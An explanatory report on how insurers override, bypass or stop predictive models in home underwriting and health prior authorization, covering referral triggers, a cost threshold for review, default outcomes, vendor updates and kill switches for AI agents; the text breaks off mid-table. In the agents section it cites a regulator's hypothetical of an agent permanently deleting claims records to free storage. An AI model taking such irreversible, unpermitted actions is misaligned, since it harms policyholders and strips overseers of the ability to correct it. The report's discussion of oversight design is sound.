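# Human override and bypass of model results in insurance decisions, and tests that consumers are not left stranded

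## Background: models, human decisions and the people affected

Insurers use predictive models to decide, or help decide, whom to cover, what to charge, which claims to pay and which treatments to approve. These models are statistical or machine-learning programs that turn data about a person, property or claim into an output such as a score, price or recommendation. An *adverse result* is an output that would deny, reduce or delay cover, a claim or care, or raise its price. Many adverse results are correct. A *wrong adverse result* is one that a careful decision based on the full facts and applicable rules would not reach. The usual safeguard is a person with the authority to set the model's result aside.

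*Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compiles four surveys that US regulators ran between 2021 and 2025. In these surveys, 88% of car insurers, 84% of health insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI or machine learning, planned to use it or were exploring it. The figures include insurers that were only planning or exploring its use, and the car figure is five years old, so they are only a rough guide to what any one customer will encounter.

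### State regulators and the NAIC

States do most of the insurance regulation in the United States. Each has an insurance department, led by a commissioner or similar official, that licenses insurers, enforces the state's insurance laws and takes complaints. The same model can therefore be subject to different rules in different states. Federal law also applies in particular areas, such as credit data and medical privacy.

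The state officials coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), their joint standard-setting body. The NAIC surveys insurers and drafts model laws and guidance, but these apply only in states that adopt them. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), a template in which each state fills in its own name and statutes. By 1 May 2026, according to the NAIC (2026), 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, while California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own regulations or guidance.

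Under the bulletin, existing insurance law applies whatever tool an insurer uses to reach a decision, and no decision may be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". Regulators expect each insurer to keep a written programme for its AI systems, put senior managers in charge of it, and match its controls to the risk to consumers. One of the five factors in judging that risk is how far humans take part in the final decision. The bulletin does not require a person to make that decision, though some states now require this for medical denials.

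The NAIC has its own term, "adverse consumer outcome", which is narrower than "adverse result". It covers only decisions that harm a consumer in a way that breaches the standards the regulator enforces. A lawful premium increase, for example, is an adverse result but not an adverse consumer outcome.

### One policy from quote to claim

When a homeowner enters an address on an insurer's website to get a quote, software can fill in or check much of the form. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026), insurers can use aerial photographs to confirm the building's footprint, number of storeys and any outbuildings. This stage produces a description of the house and a provisional price.

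In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to accept the risk and on what terms. A model may produce an eligibility decision, a placement in a better or worse tier, or an order for an inspection. Computer-vision tools, which extract structured data from images, turn an aerial photograph into a roof condition score. In the NAIC's *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (2023), 91 of the 194 home insurers surveyed reported using their more advanced models in underwriting. Most of those uses were automatic denials, inputs to denials that people make, or checks on whether policy details are correct. Roof data was among the models' most common inputs.

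A pricing model estimates what similar policies cost in claims and converts the estimate into rating factors. In a hypothetical example, a base rate of $1,000 is multiplied by 1.30 for an old roof and 0.95 for a burglar alarm, giving a premium of $1,235. The regulators who ran the home survey concluded that most home insurers still price with older statistical techniques, and suspected that state transparency requirements were partly why. The price rule is often a *filed rate*, which the insurer has submitted to the state regulator and must apply as filed. An employee who thinks a price is unfair may therefore have no power to change it for one customer.

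When the policy comes up for renewal a year later, the insurer looks at the house again. Newer photographs may show a pool, a pile of debris or worn shingles, which can trigger an underwriter's review, a request for repairs or different terms. The output in effect sorts customers into those to renew, those to renew on new terms and those to drop.

When a homeowner makes a claim after a storm, models sort claims by urgency and complexity (triage), flag possible fraud, and estimate damage from photographs. In the home survey, 44 insurers used models for triage and 36 used them to evaluate images of losses. Only two used them to set the settlement amount, compared with 50 in the earlier survey of car insurers. A couple of home insurers were researching how models might approve or deny claims. The fieldwork for the home survey is more than three years old, and its numbers are more likely to be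 too low now than too high.

Carrier Management notes that roof scores can influence underwriting tiers, inspection decisions and claim triage, so one wrong score can affect the same house at each stage. Insurers differ on whether owners can correct such errors. The NAIC asked home insurers whether customers could challenge or correct their data outside the process that federal credit-reporting law requires. Many did not answer, but of those that did, 60% said yes for rating and underwriting, and slightly under half said yes for claims.

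Health insurers also decide whether to approve medical care. In *prior authorization*, the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. In the wider practice of *utilization management*, it also checks whether care that has already begun is still necessary. Cole and colleagues report that 62% of the 93 health insurers in the 2025 survey used, planned to use or were exploring AI for prior authorization, and 60% for utilization management. Some of these uses are clerical. *AI & Health Insurance*, a presentation that argues against legal limits on AI in prior authorization, lists tools that pull data from a patient's record and find test results in it.

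Other tools produce something much closer to a decision. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) describes two. Cigna's PXDX system reportedly flags a claim when the diagnosis code and the treatment code do not match. UnitedHealthcare and Humana use nH Predict when assessing care after a hospital stay. According to press reports and lawsuits, it uses the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and functional status to produce an "optimal" number of days in a nursing or rehabilitation facility.

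### Support, augmentation and automation

US regulators sort models by how much of a decision they leave to a person. The NAIC's draft *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a questionnaire for examiners, defines the categories. The NAIC reported that twelve states began piloting it in March 2026.

*Support* means that the system provides information without suggesting a decision. For example, a program estimates hail damage from photographs, and the adjuster (the employee who investigates and values the loss) settles the claim. *Augmentation* means that the system suggests an answer and a person decides, as when a triage model recommends the fast track for a claim and a claims manager agrees or refuses. *Automation* means that no human intervenes, as when an underwriting model declines an application and the system sends the letter.

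Automation, augmentation and support are all common uses of models. In the home survey, more than 60% of the models that estimate losses from images were used for support, and more than 60% of the triage models were used for augmentation. In underwriting, about half of the models were automated, a third provided support and a sixth augmented a person's decision.

These labels describe how an insurer has set up a system, which can differ a good deal from what its staff do. ProPublica reported, in an investigation that Schwarcz recounts, that Cigna's physicians signed off large batches of PXDX denials without opening patients' files. Over two months Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, and the physicians spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system counts as augmentation because a doctor formally decided every request. But a mismatch of codes does not prove that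 a treatment was unnecessary, and it is hard to see how a doctor could judge that in 1.2 seconds.

The supplement's category of "direct consumer impact" includes augmentation and automation but excludes support. That seems a little too simple, because if an underwriter knows nothing about a roof except its score, the score can determine the decision even without a recommendation.

### A repaired roof and 45 days

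A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms for human intervention, which are easily confused. A storm damages a roof in Massachusetts in March. An aircraft photographs the house in April, and a roofer repairs the damage in May. In August, the insurer's aerial-image model processes the April photograph and marks the roof as damaged, and the renewal system sends the homeowner a non-renewal notice 45 days before the policy expires. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 193P* requires the insurer to give at least 45 days' notice and state its specific reasons.

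Errors of this kind happen. The Concord Monitor (2025) reported that New Hampshire's insurance department had received several complaints about non-renewals over roof conditions "mistakenly identified in aerial photographs". The Maine Bureau of Insurance, in *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers*, listed complaints about photographs more than 18 months old and photographs of the wrong building. A limit on the age of images would not have helped the homeowner here, because the April photograph is four months old. Kentucky's regulator, for example, wants a date stamp from the last twelve months, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Kentucky bulletin regarding satellite and aerial imagery for nonrenewal cancellation and denials* (2026).

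The homeowner emails the roofer's receipt to the insurer. A *referral* occurs if someone there takes the case out of automated processing and passes it to an underwriter. The underwriter is the *reviewer*, the person with authority to decide a referred case (in other cases, a claims adjuster or a clinician). A referral does not by itself withdraw the notice or pause the 45 days.

An *override* happens when the underwriter reads the repair receipt, rejects the model's finding and renews the policy. It replaces the model's result only in that case, so a neighbor who has also repaired their roof may still have a nonrenewal notice.

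In a *bypass*, the insurer decides the case without a result from the model. A rule might send every house with a recent roofing permit to a physical inspection instead of the image model. An underwriter might choose to do the same for a single house, or staff might work from the file because the image service is down. A bypass differs from an override, in which the underwriter has the model's result and disagrees with it.

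A *model stop* acts on the model itself. Suppose the insurer discovers that its April photographs predate repairs across the county. It switches off the roof model for that county or goes back to an earlier version, and the affected cases then bypass the model. Notices already in the post still stand unless someone withdraws them, so the stop alone does not help the homeowner whose case prompted it.

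An *appeal* is a consumer's formal request that the insurer or an outside body reconsider a decision. Whether the homeowner can appeal depends on the state. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance explains in a consumer guide, *The Truth about Your Roof* (2024), that neither state law nor the insurance contract provides a formal appeal against non-renewal. Owners may still send in documents such as a roofer's receipt, but this is only a request that may lead to a referral. In *Underwriting Actions Based on the Use of Aerial Imaging* (2025), the Division expects insurers to review such documents promptly and adjust their decisions accordingly. In Maine, the same homeowner could appeal by demanding a hearing. The homeowner could see the evidence, and the insurer would bear the burden of proving its reason.

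The *default outcome* is what happens if nobody acts before the deadline. In this case, the policy ends on day 45. The *override path* is every step from the trigger for review to the changed decision taking effect. Here, someone must open the homeowner's email and recognise it as a dispute, an underwriter must receive the file and decide, and someone must then cancel the non-renewal in the policy system. If the underwriter decides in the homeowner's favour on day 40 but no one updates the system, the policy still ends on day 45.

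### When a consumer is stranded

A *stranded consumer* is a person who is held back by a model's result, or by its failure to produce one, and who cannot get a timely enough decision from a human with the authority to make it. Reaching a call-centre agent who can only read out the notice does not count as getting such a decision. This is a working definition; neither the NAIC's bulletin nor its draft supplement defines the term.

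The homeowner is stranded if day 45 passes before anyone reads the receipt. The Massachusetts FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort for people no company will cover, may limit the harm, but the homeowner would still have no decision about the roof.

A homeowner whose renewal goes through after an underwriter finally reads the receipt on day 44 has had a miserable six weeks but was never stranded. A correct denial also doesn't strand anyone merely because it is unwelcome. If the roof really is failing and a reviewer upholds the non-renewal after studying the owner's photographs, the owner loses the policy but isn't stranded, because the reviewer could have decided otherwise.

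A harder case is an owner whose roof is failing and who gets no answer from the insurer. This owner meets all three conditions and so fits the definition, even though a reviewer would probably have upheld the result. Including them seems right, because the insurer cannot tell this owner from the one with the new shingles until someone looks at the file.

The closest idea in the legal literature is Schwarcz's "procedural injury", which occurs when an insurer denies, reduces or delays a claim without meaningful human review, adequate explanation or a real chance for the customer to be heard. Schwarcz counts the injury even when the decision was accurate and on time, but discusses only claims, not quotes or renewals. US courts have mostly not gone this far. Bad faith law lets policyholders recover more than the unpaid benefit when an insurer handles a claim unreasonably, but Schwarcz writes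 that in almost every state they must at least show that the coverage decision was wrong.

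## How results are overridden, cases sent around the model, and models stopped

When the underwriter reads the roofer's receipt, the override process is about halfway done. Before that, something has to trigger a review, and someone has to refer the case and get the file to a person with enough authority. Afterward, that person has to record a decision, several computer systems have to change, and the homeowner has to find out. The homeowner can lose the policy if even one step fails. If seven steps each work 95% of the time and fail independently, at least one step fails in about 30% of cases.

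### From trigger to notice

The trigger may be a rule in the software, an employee's doubt or a message from the consumer. In the Massachusetts example it is an email with a receipt attached. The email may go to a mailbox that nobody reads, a clerk may file it as general correspondence because the homeowner never wrote the word "dispute", or a chatbot may answer it. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers, records a talk to state regulators in August 2026 by Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers. Most of the AI agents that Imsirovic sees at insurers do low-stakes work such as answering common questions. Gennady Stolyarov II, a Nevada regulator, said that a chatbot's false answer is "fundamentally correctable" because an employee can step in with the right one. This helps only customers who ask again before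 the deadline, and a homeowner who reads that the decision is final has little reason to ask again.

A referral puts the case in someone's queue. It fails if the queue belongs to the wrong team, if the case arrives without the policy's end date, or if there are too few reviewers. A shortage of reviewers can develop unnoticed through what Imsirovic described as "fragile tool layering", in which an insurer adds a tool to an existing process without changing the workflow or who is responsible for it. The pilot goes well, more staff start using the tool, and only later does the company notice that the process was never adapted to the wider use. For example, two underwriters who could clear the referrals from a pilot in one county will not keep up with those from a whole state.

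One question in version 5.0 of the regulators' draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which the NAIC papers include, covers systems that directly affect consumers. An insurer should say whether volumes are high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it brought the system in. The staffing part is useful because the underwriters an insurer lets go when it automates underwriting are the people who could have reviewed the referrals.

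The underwriter also needs a file that contains the consumer's own evidence, the source and date of each input, the specific reason for the result and the deadline. If the file holds only the score, the April photograph and the word "damaged", the underwriter will see damage in the photograph and reasonably agree with the model. With the roofer's receipt and the date of the photograph added, the same underwriter can reach the opposite decision in a minute.

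Imsirovic considered a review meaningful if the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. Time is the easiest of these to check. At the speed ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months in question.

Authority limits can hold up a case even when the answer is obvious. For example, an insurer might let a junior underwriter renew houses worth up to $500,000 but require a senior colleague's signature above that. If a house is worth $620,000 and the senior colleague is on holiday, the file waits while the 45-day period runs. A lopsided limit does more damage over time. If an underwriter can confirm a non-renewal alone but needs a second signature to reverse it, disagreeing with the model takes more work than agreeing,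 which gives busy underwriters a reason to agree. Nobody at the company has the authority to change some results, such as a price that follows from a filed rate.

The reviewer then records the decision with a *reason code*, a short label from a fixed list. The code can help later homeowners by showing whoever runs the model why it was overridden. If underwriters pick "photograph predates repair" for forty homes in one county in a month, that is a strong sign that something is wrong with the photographs. If they pick "other" or "business exception" instead, the overrides look like favours to customers and the model appears to be fine. An insurer that later retrains a model on past decisions can carry this misreading into the new model.

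After overriding a result, the insurer has to change everything that depended on it. It must update the policy's status and issue a renewal invoice. The homeowner's mortgage lender may also have received the non-renewal notice, and may buy its own cover for the house and charge the homeowner. In health insurance, a reviewer may approve ten more days in a nursing facility while the facility's billing office still has the old end date, and the patient may then go home on the date the model produced.

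An automated program can also reverse an override, even when everyone has done their job. Suppose the underwriter sets the policy to "renew" on day 20 but changes only the decision, so the roof score of 12 out of 100 stays in the database. On day 27, a weekly program searches for policies that expire soon and have a roof score below 40. It sets this policy back to "non-renew" and prints another letter. The second letter comes too late to give the 45 days' notice that Massachusetts requires, which may give the homeowner a legal argument but does not reinstate the policy.

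If staff correct only the score, the imagery vendor's next delivery may overwrite the correction with the old value. The insurer also needs to store the override as a separate record, which the weekly program must check before it changes any status. The record should expire at some point, because even a new roof wears out. A sensible time is when a photograph taken after the repair arrives. Before closing the case, staff can run the weekly program on that one policy to check the result.

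The old finding can also remain in newer systems. Imsirovic pointed out that some AI systems carry information from one task to the next, and asked whether an insurer can, at a policyholder's request, correct or delete what such a system has stored. If "roof damaged" stays in that memory, correcting the policy database will not remove it.

The last step is to notify the homeowner. A letter that says "your policy has been renewed" is more useful if it also withdraws the earlier letter, identified by its date, because the homeowner would otherwise have two contradictory documents. The notice also has to arrive quickly, since a homeowner who hears nothing until day 44 may already have bought a second policy, perhaps a worse one.

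### What should trigger a referral

Insurers can choose among several triggers. The repaired roof is a good test of them because the model's assessment of the photograph is correct.

An insurer using a *score band* refers a case to a reviewer when its score falls within a set range, usually close to the cut-off. If scores under 40 lead to non-renewal, the insurer might refer everything from 30 to 39, because an error of a few points could change the outcome for a house at 38 but not for one at 5. The repaired roof scored 12, so this band would not have sent it to a reviewer. Insurers can also set bands by dollar amount, for instance by referring every claim denial above $25,000. Reviewers then see the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, though not necessarily those where mistakes are common.

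*Low confidence* uses the model's own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. In a well-calibrated model, results with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. On cases unlike those in its training data, a model can lose this calibration and give high confidence to wrong results. The roof model might give 97% confidence that the shingles in the April photograph are damaged, and be right, but the insurer wants to know their condition in August. Generative AI, which writes text, may provide no usable confidence number, and Imsirovic warned that its output can sound confident when it is wrong.

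*Missing or unusual data* works better here. A rule can refer the case if the last building permit is newer than the photograph, without judging the condition of the roof. But it needs permit data, and many small repairs never generate a permit. The mismatched codes that Cigna's PXDX system flagged could have served as this kind of trigger, since they are a good reason for a doctor to open the file.

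*Excluded case types* are kinds of cases the insurer has decided in advance not to leave to the model, such as slate roofs if the training photographs showed mostly asphalt shingles. The NAIC's draft supplement has a field for these exclusions, covering limits on a model's uses and on inputs outside the range of its training data. Exclusions catch only the cases the insurer has thought of, so recently repaired roofs, for example, have to be on the list before the storm.

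*A reviewer's own doubt* can catch errors that no rule anticipates. A claims adjuster who knows that a street flooded last week can doubt a fraud flag on three claims from the same row of houses without needing a confidence score. This check depends on a person looking at the case, so it is absent from fully automated underwriting.

*A consumer's request* is often the only trigger that brings new facts. The homeowner knows about the May repair, but nobody at the insurer does. The notice must give a specific enough reason for the consumer to know which facts matter. A homeowner told only that "Your property no longer meets our guidelines" would not know to send a roofer's receipt. People who assume that a computer must have checked do not ask at all. An insurer that relied on requests alone would correct errors mainly for customers who are confident, well organised and free during office hours.

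Score bands and confidence therefore fail to catch the error about the repaired roof, and no employee gets the chance to doubt the result. The other triggers depend on permit data, foresight or a good letter. Score bands and confidence are also the easiest triggers to build, because the model already produces the numbers. An insurer that uses only these two will catch errors in borderline cases but miss those the model makes with high confidence.

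### When a referral is worth its cost

Reviewers cost money and make mistakes too, so referring every adverse result to them is not necessarily the safest policy. Simple algebra shows when a referral does more good than harm.

Take one adverse result that the insurer could either let stand or refer. Let *p* be the chance that it is wrong and *L* the harm that a correction would avoid. If the result stands, the expected harm is *p·L*. If the insurer refers it, the review costs *c*. The reviewer corrects a wrong result with chance *q*, so the expected harm from errors that survive is *p·(1 − q)·L*. The reviewer may also spoil a right result, for instance by renewing a house whose roof really is about to fail. Call the chance of that *r* and the resulting harm *M*. It adds *(1 − p)·r·M*. Referral is the better choice when

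*p·L > c + p·(1 − q)·L + (1 − p)·r·M*

and subtracting *p·(1 − q)·L* from both sides leaves

*p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·r·M*

On the left is the harm that the review can be expected to prevent. On the right are its cost and the harm it can be expected to cause. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which a case deserves a reviewer:

*p\* = (c + r·M) ÷ (q·L + r·M)*

Suppose that each kind of mistake costs $8,000, a review costs $60, and the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong results but makes 2% of right ones wrong. The threshold is then 220 ÷ 4,960, or about 4.4%. The table varies these illustrative values one at a time.

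| Assumption changed | Refer when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Reviewer corrects 10% of wrong results instead of 60% | 23% |
| Review costs nothing | 3.2% |
| Reviewer never spoils a right result | 1.3% |
| Reviewer spoils 10% of right results instead of 2% | 15% |
| Both kinds of mistake cost $800 instead of $8,000 | 15% |
| Insurer counts only $1,000 of the consumer's $8,000 loss | 29% |

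The reviewer's skill affects the threshold far more than the reviewer's pay does. Making the review free lowers the threshold by about a percentage point, while a reviewer who rarely corrects anything raises it fivefold. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers correct errors, but the file plainly affects it. An underwriter with only the April photograph may have a *q* close to 0.1, and adding the receipt could raise it above 0.6. An insurer that improves its files can justify reviewing many more cases with the same staff.

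The last row is the most troubling. The consumer bears *L*, and the insurer pays *c* and usually *M*. An insurer that counts only its own losses might value a wrong non-renewal at perhaps $1,000, for a lost customer and a possible complaint, and would refer cases only when the chance of error passed 29%. If it counted the consumer's full loss, it would refer them from 4.4%. This gap gives regulators a reason not to leave referral rules entirely to insurers. The formula also undervalues small losses that matter a great deal to poor households, for whom losing $800 can mean a missed rent payment.

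Under the rule, reviewing the cases picked out by a trigger can be worthwhile even when reviewing every case is not. Suppose 30 of 1,000 adverse roof results are wrong, an average chance of error of 3%, which is below the threshold. Reviewing all 1,000 would correct 18 errors, worth $144,000, but would cost $60,000 in reviewers' time and about $155,000 in correct results wrongly changed, for a net loss of about $71,000. Now suppose a trigger picks out 100 cases that include 15 of the 30 errors. Reviewing only those would correct nine errors, worth $72,000, at a cost of $6,000 in time and $13,600 in correct results wrongly changed, for a net gain of $52,400. The homeowners affected by the 15 errors outside the flagged group would need another way to get a review.

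Cases in which the consumer sends evidence pass the test easily. Even if only a third of homeowners who enclose a roofer's receipt are right, their cases exceed the 23% threshold for a poor reviewer. The calculation does not apply where the law requires a person to decide, as it does in some states for medical denials.

In practice, *p* is the hardest number to find. Overturned referrals show only how often the referred cases were wrong. An insurer also has to send a random sample of unreferred cases to careful reviewers, because otherwise its estimate will depend on the referral triggers it is trying to evaluate.

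### When nobody acts

A referred case may not be decided before the deadline, so the insurer or the law has to set a default outcome. In the homeowner's case, the simplest defaults are to let the non-renewal stand or to renew the policy for a year. If nobody has reviewed the case, letting the non-renewal stand has an expected harm of *p·L* and renewing has an expected harm of *(1 − p)·M*, where *p* is the probability that the model's result is wrong, *L* is the harm from a wrong non-renewal, and *M* is the harm from a wrong renewal. If both harms are $8,000, renewal is the better default only when the result is more likely wrong than right. Few models are wrong that often, so on this reasoning the adverse result should usually stand.

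That conclusion holds only if the choice is all or nothing, but the insurer could extend the policy by 30 days while it finishes the review. If the roof is failing, a month of extra risk might cost $150 rather than $8,000. With a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors, the extension is worth giving whenever the chance of error exceeds about 3%. A claims department can similarly pay the undisputed part of a claim while it argues about the rest. The case for continuing care during a review is stronger still when a patient is partway through treatment, because a later approval cannot give back the missed weeks of recovery.

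If a non-renewal stands when the insurer doesn't respond, a slow insurer saves money on every case it never reaches. Extending the policy until the insurer responds means that delay costs the insurer money, which gives managers a reason to hire reviewers. It also gives them a reason to uphold all pending non-renewals in bulk the day before the deadline, so the reviews themselves need to be checked. Some homeowners would request a review just to gain a month. Allowing only one extension per photograph would limit that cost without turning away the homeowner with the receipt.

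A default has to be built into the software as well as written in the manual. If the policy system ends cover on day 45 unless someone enters a different instruction, cover ends by default, regardless of the insurer's written procedure.

### Cases that go around the model

Bypassing the model and sending an inspector straight to the house has one advantage over an override, because the inspector assesses the roof before any score can influence the assessment. But a bypass is slower and more expensive, and a three-week wait for an inspector can do as much harm as the score would have done.

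Bypasses caused by a failure need the most care, since nobody chooses them. When the image service goes down, the underwriting system receives no score, and a programmer must have decided in advance how it handles that. If the system stores the missing score as zero on a scale where zero is the worst roof, every house affected by the outage will be recorded as having the worst roof. A safer design gives missing scores their own status and refers those cases to an underwriter.

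A bypass at one stage may not cover the others. An underwriter may set aside a model's score at renewal but leave it in place for the claims department, where it could slow the same homeowner's claim after the next storm. Staff can also misuse a bypass to do favours for some customers or make trouble for others. The insurer should log who sent each case around the model and why.

### Stopping a model

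Stopping a model is suited to errors that repeat. At a hypothetical insurer, the roof model assesses 2,000 houses a day and produces 200 adverse results, of which 3%, or six, are normally wrong. Then the insurer receives a batch of photographs taken before the roofs were repaired, and the share of wrong adverse results rises to 12%. The 18 extra errors a day, at $8,000 each, cause $144,000 of harm daily. Reviewers with a *q* of 0.6 would leave 40% of the errors uncorrected even if they saw every case.

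Someone needs the power to stop a model on the first day of a problem. A committee that meets monthly will act too late. An on-call analyst can act quickly, but may hesitate to stop a system that brings in most of the company's business, or may stop it over a harmless fluctuation. One workable arrangement is to let a duty manager stop the model immediately for a day or two, and have a more senior person decide whether to extend the stop or restart the model. That senior person should not have a sales target that depends on the model.

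Regulators can also force an insurer to stop using a model. The NAIC's draft supplement lists cease-and-desist orders among the actions a regulator may have taken over a model. None of the draft's questions covers who inside the insurer may order a stop. The closest is a checklist item on whether the company evaluates if its systems still suit their purpose. For AI agents, Imsirovic wanted evidence of a "kill switch" that returns the process to a safe state and of a person with the authority to override what the agent does.

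Switching everything off is rarely the best first response. For a model that drifts or performs badly, Imsirovic named milder options, such as adjusting a threshold, limiting the model's use or adding human review. In the hypothetical case, the insurer could hold the 200 adverse notices a day and let the 1,800 favourable results through. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 200 by hand would take about five underwriters, while reviewing all 2,000 would take nearly fifty. Some held notices would miss the 45-day mark, and the insurer may have to keep insuring a few roofs it would rightly have dropped, but that still looks much cheaper than $144,000 a day.

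Returning to an earlier version keeps the work automated, provided that version still runs. This is difficult because a modern AI system includes more than a model. Imsirovic listed the prompt, the information the system retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. An insurer that restores last month's model but keeps this month's instructions and permissions is running a combination that nobody has tested. To show how much these other parts matter, Imsirovic cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute raised the limit on tokens, the units of text that models process, from 10 million to 100 million for existing models in simulated cyberattacks. Performance improved by 59% without retraining.

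The older version will have faults too, and the insurer may have retired it because of them. If it relied on the same April photographs, going back to it would not help. An insurer should know in advance which version is safe to return to for which kinds of failure.

If there is no safe version, people have to do the work. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, suggested at the August meeting that insurers plan for this as part of disaster recovery, much as they plan for the sudden loss of a key employee. The comparison is helpful but somewhat understates the problem. Colleagues can usually cover for one missing person, but the roof model does the work of nearly fifty, and an insurer that has automated for some years may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to do it. Stopping a model without enough staff to take over replaces wrong decisions with a backlog. Handling cases in order of deadline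 rather than arrival at least means that the people with the least time left are helped first.

None of this withdraws the notices already sent. To do that, the insurer must use the model version and the photograph's date on each file to find every case the faulty version affected, and reopen those cases without waiting for complaints. *AI for Better Insurance*, a report for the Australian insurance industry (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), cites Robodebt, the Australian government's automated system for claiming back welfare payments, as a warning about automated decisions. It attributes Robodebt's failures to too little oversight, transparency and adaptability. An insurer that cannot trace which customers a model affected will have trouble repairing the harm even after it has stopped the model.

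### Models that belong to a vendor

Many insurers rent their models from vendors and can see the score but cannot change how it is produced. The draft supplement has a field for whether the company can modify each high-risk model. An insurer that cannot modify a model can still move its own cut-off, refuse certain photographs, refer more cases or stop using the score. It cannot repair a fault in the model, and it may be unable to return to the old version, since the vendor may have withdrawn that version for all customers at once.

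A vendor's update can change which houses face non-renewal without any decision by the insurer. Suppose an update lowers every roof score by five points and the insurer's cut-off stays at 40. If 3% of 100,000 houses used to score below 40 and 7% below 45, the number facing non-renewal rises from 3,000 to 7,000, though the roofs have not changed. Imsirovic warned regulators about vendor changes of this sort. An insurer needs notice of important updates and the right to test them, and these rights depend on its contract. According to Imsirovic, they can be much harder to obtain than controls inside the company. A small insurer has little bargaining power against a vendor that supplies half the market.

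If the contract doesn't cover this, the insurer can run its own check. It keeps a sample of a few hundred houses with known roofs, scores them again each week, and holds adverse notices if the scores change. The check doesn't require access to the vendor's code. It would catch the five-point drop within a week, but it would miss a fault that affects only roof types outside the sample.

Switching vendors is the last resort, and Imsirovic used the term "portability" for how hard this is. A score that feeds underwriting, inspections and claims is difficult to remove quickly. When many insurers use the same vendor, one weakness can affect them all, and a homeowner whose insurer stops using a score may find that the next company uses it too.

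### Agents that have already acted

An AI agent, as the draft supplement defines it, can pursue a goal through several steps without a person's input at each one. It might read a claim, check the policy, approve the amount and send the money. A reviewer has time to step in between a scoring model's result and its effect, but with an agent may have only a few seconds.

Imsirovic said AI agents at insurers are mostly in early pilots, which companies keep small partly out of caution about regulation, but agents are spreading fast elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%, and the number of servers through which agents can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. The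 figures show what insurers can now buy, but they cover developers in general and do not show how many insurers use such tools.

A kill switch stops an agent from acting again but does not undo what it has already done. Some actions are easier for the insurer to reverse than others. It can pull back a letter that is still in the print queue. It can reinstate a cancelled motor policy as if cover had never lapsed, but a police officer may already have stopped the driver and found no valid insurance. It can ask for a mistaken claim payment back, though the customer may have spent the money on repairs in good faith. Stolyarov gives the example of an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to free up storage, which a later override could not reverse.

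Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a family from an old home policy to a new one, and an employee switches it off after it has cancelled the old policy but before it has issued the new one. The family then has no home insurance. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each process in advance, which in this case means either restoring the old policy or completing the new one. They also need a log detailed enough to show exactly how far the agent got.

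Because some actions are much harder to reverse than others, most of the protection has to come before the agent acts. Imsirovic proposed that the level of approval depend on the action, with looking up information treated differently from changing cover or issuing a payment. An insurer could let an agent read files freely, make it wait 48 hours before a cancellation takes effect, and require a person's approval for anything it cannot undo. The wait restores the delay that automation removed. Actions that favour the customer need fewer of these safeguards. Wrongly paying a $200 claim costs the insurer $200, and delaying every small payment to prevent such errors would hurt far more customers than it helped.

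### Connecticut's proposal

Under a proposal from Connecticut, one of the twelve states piloting the supplement, insurers "would need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions", Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. The proposal also covers continuing tests of AI in underwriting and claims.

The state's existing bulletin, MC-25, dates from February 2024 and closely follows the NAIC's template, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' commentary. It calls for a written programme that sets out who has authority over AI systems, the chain of command and how staff escalate a problem. Escalation brings a problem to the right manager, but a mechanism that halts an action has to work on the system itself, possibly before the manager can respond, which matters considerably when an AI agent can cancel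 a policy in seconds.

Much will depend on how "unauthorized" is interpreted. The word ordinarily covers an agent that pays a claim above its limit or deletes records without permission. It may not cover an agent that is allowed to cancel policies and wrongly cancels one because of an out-of-date photograph, even though the homeowner would still need an underwriter to read the receipt.

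## Denials that a person must decide

A growing number of laws allow only a qualified person to refuse care. A model may still sort requests and summarise a patient's file, and it can usually approve care.

Health insurers used this arrangement long before they had AI. J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council told state lawmakers in November 2025 that in prior authorization, a nurse could approve a request but only a doctor could deny it. *Draft Minutes* (2025) records the discussion. It was published by the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers that writes model insurance laws. The new statutes give the model roughly the same role the nurse had.

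Under this arrangement, clinicians review the requests where a mistake would hurt the patient rather than the insurer, and the reviews take fairly little time. If a model approves 800 of 1,000 requests and clinicians spend ten minutes on each of the other 200, they need about 33 hours, compared with 167 hours to review all 1,000.

The model still has some influence over denials. A clinician who receives only those 200 requests knows that each has already failed an automated test, even if the software makes no recommendation. The insurer also chooses how confident the model must be to approve a request, which determines how many requests reach the clinicians.

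### Six sets of rules for health insurance

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who must decide or review | Results covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | In force since 1 January 2025 | Licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Denial, delay or modification based on medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | In force since 1 September 2025 | A person, because no automated system may make the decision even partly | Findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental |
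| Arizona HB 2175 | In force since 1 July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Denial of a claim or prior authorization involving medical necessity |
| Alabama SB 63 | In force since 1 October 2026 | Licensed physician or other competent health professional | Denial, delay or modification of a prior authorization request |
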